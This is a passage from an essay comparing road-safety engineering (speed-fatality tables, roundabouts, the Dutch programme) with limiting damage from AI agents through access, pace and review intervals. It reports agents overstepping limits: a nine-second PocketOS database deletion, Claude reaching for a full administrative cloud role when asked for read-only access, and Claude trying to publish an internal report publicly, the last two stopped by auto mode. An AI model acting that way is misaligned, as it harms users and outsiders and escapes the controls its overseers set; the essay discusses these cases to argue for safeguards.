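| 20 mph | 95% | Ewing and Dumbaugh |
| 30 mph | 55% | Ewing and Dumbaugh |
| 40 mph | 15% | Ewing and Dumbaugh |
| 23 mph | 90% | National Academies |
| 42 mph | 50% | National Academies |
| 58 mph | 10% | National Academies |

At about 40 mph, one set of estimates shows most pedestrians dying, while the other shows about half surviving. The older samples may have missed people with minor injuries, just as police reports miss many harmless barrier crashes. The estimates are closer at low speeds. A pooled analysis cited in *Effect of reducing the posted speed limit to 30 km per hour*, a study of Toronto, puts the risk of death at 5 percent at 30 km/h (19 mph).

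The National Academies therefore recommend no more than 20 mph where cars mix with people on foot, and no more than 30 mph where one car could hit another from the side. Faster traffic needs physical separation. Sweden has built thousands of kilometres of rural road with a cable barrier down the middle, which stops drifting cars from hitting oncoming traffic. The Safe System keeps the forgiving roadside on fast roads, and lowers the speed where a street cannot be made forgiving for everyone on it. Trees can also stay on slow residential streets, since the International Transport Forum says they are unlikely to be a hazard where traffic stays below 40 km/h.

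Ewing and Dumbaugh report that when American agencies converted 24 intersections to roundabouts, crashes fell by 39 percent, but crashes that killed or incapacitated someone fell by about 90 percent. Drivers still made mistakes, but they collided at lower speeds and gentler angles.

The effects of national programmes are harder to measure because cars and medical care improve at the same time. Aarts (2023), in *Road Safety Thematic Report*, cites an estimate that the Dutch programme, which included lower limits, redesigned roads and more enforcement, cut road deaths in 2007 by 30 percent compared with what would have happened without it. The benefits were two to four times the costs. The estimate depends on how deaths without the programme were calculated, but the size of the effect is plausible given how lower speeds affect individual crashes.

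### Access, pace and running time

An AI agent has no kinetic energy, and no law of physics fixes how much harm its mistakes do. For a mistake that the agent repeats, though, a rough formula is possible:

total damage = damage per action × actions per minute × minutes until someone stops it

An agent's speed and the time between checks determine how much damage it can do, up to a limit set by its access. Suppose an agent enters the wrong price in 20 customer records a minute. If someone checks its work every 15 minutes, it can spoil 300 records between checks. If it runs unattended for an eight-hour night, it can spoil 9,600. Doubling both its speed and the time between checks quadruples the possible damage. But if its credentials give it access to only 500 records, it cannot spoil more than 500, however long it runs.

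A single action can sometimes do all the damage. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a person watching the screen would have had too little time to stop it, like the driver at 40 mph who has not yet reached the brake. A slower agent would have done the same damage with the same command. For this kind of mistake, the useful limits are on what the agent can access and what it can permanently destroy.

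Inside Anthropic, auto mode stopped an action that shows how access can grow during a task. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it tried to use a role that would have granted full administrative control of the company's cloud account. Nothing would have broken immediately, but any later mistake by whoever held that role could have been far more serious.

Long unattended runs can still be reasonable when someone must approve the agent's work before it takes effect. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs research agents overnight, and its engineers review the proposed changes in the morning. Adobe uses a similar arrangement for pricing and promotional pages in more than 90 countries. A wrong price in a proposal wastes some of an engineer's time, but if it went live overnight, it could reach customers around the world before staff saw it.

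A company could set limits for agents much as the Dutch set speeds for roads. An agent working on a copy of the records could run all night at full speed. One that changes live records might have to stop after 100 changes until somebody checks a sample. One that writes to customers might draft messages but not send them. The figure of 100 is invented, and a real limit should depend on how much damage the company can repair. Setting limits this way does not require the company to guess how likely the agent is to make a mistake, which is the number companies know least about.

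### People who never chose the product

The AI counterpart of a pedestrian is someone harmed by another person's use of a product. Examples include the travellers who turned up for rental cars while PocketOS's database was missing, and the opposing parties in cases where a lawyer filed invented citations.

Many safeguards do little for people who are affected by an AI product but don't use it. A permission prompt leaves the decision to the user, who may accept a risk because somebody else will bear most of it. A disclaimer warns the person who reads the chatbot's answer, but not the relative or client who depends on what that person does with it. Undo usually restores the user's own data. If a bookkeeper's agent sends a client a false demand for payment, she can correct her records in a minute, but the client may already have paid.

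Undo could even make things worse for outsiders, just as safer cars could for pedestrians. A bookkeeper who used to check 100 invoices a month by hand may let her agent send 500 unread once she knows she can restore any of them. Her own losses might fall while more of her clients receive wrong bills. This may not happen, but a company that measured only its customers' losses would not notice if it did.

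The flail-space model used in crash tests estimates the danger only to someone inside the car. Similarly, the published examples in Anthropic's severity scale for flagged sessions all describe damage to the user or the user's organisation. The published scale does not explain how to score a leak of one patient's medical history, which might be minor for a large company but disastrous for the patient.

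Other limits protect outsiders whether or not the user is careful. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode stopped the attempt. The hard deny on sending secrets outside the user's systems is stricter than the treatment of most risky actions. This makes sense when the secrets belong to other people, because a user who can agree to risk his own files has no right to agree for everyone named in them.

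Measures that protect outsiders can also protect the user. Dumbaugh and Li (2010), in *Designing for the Safety of Pedestrians, Cyclists, and Motorists in Urban Environments*, found that the same street features made pedestrians, cyclists and motorists safer. Similarly, a cap on how many messages an agent can send before someone reads a sample would save the bookkeeper some embarrassment and reduce the number of wrong bills her clients receive. But the cap would also slow her down, and she decides whether to keep it on.
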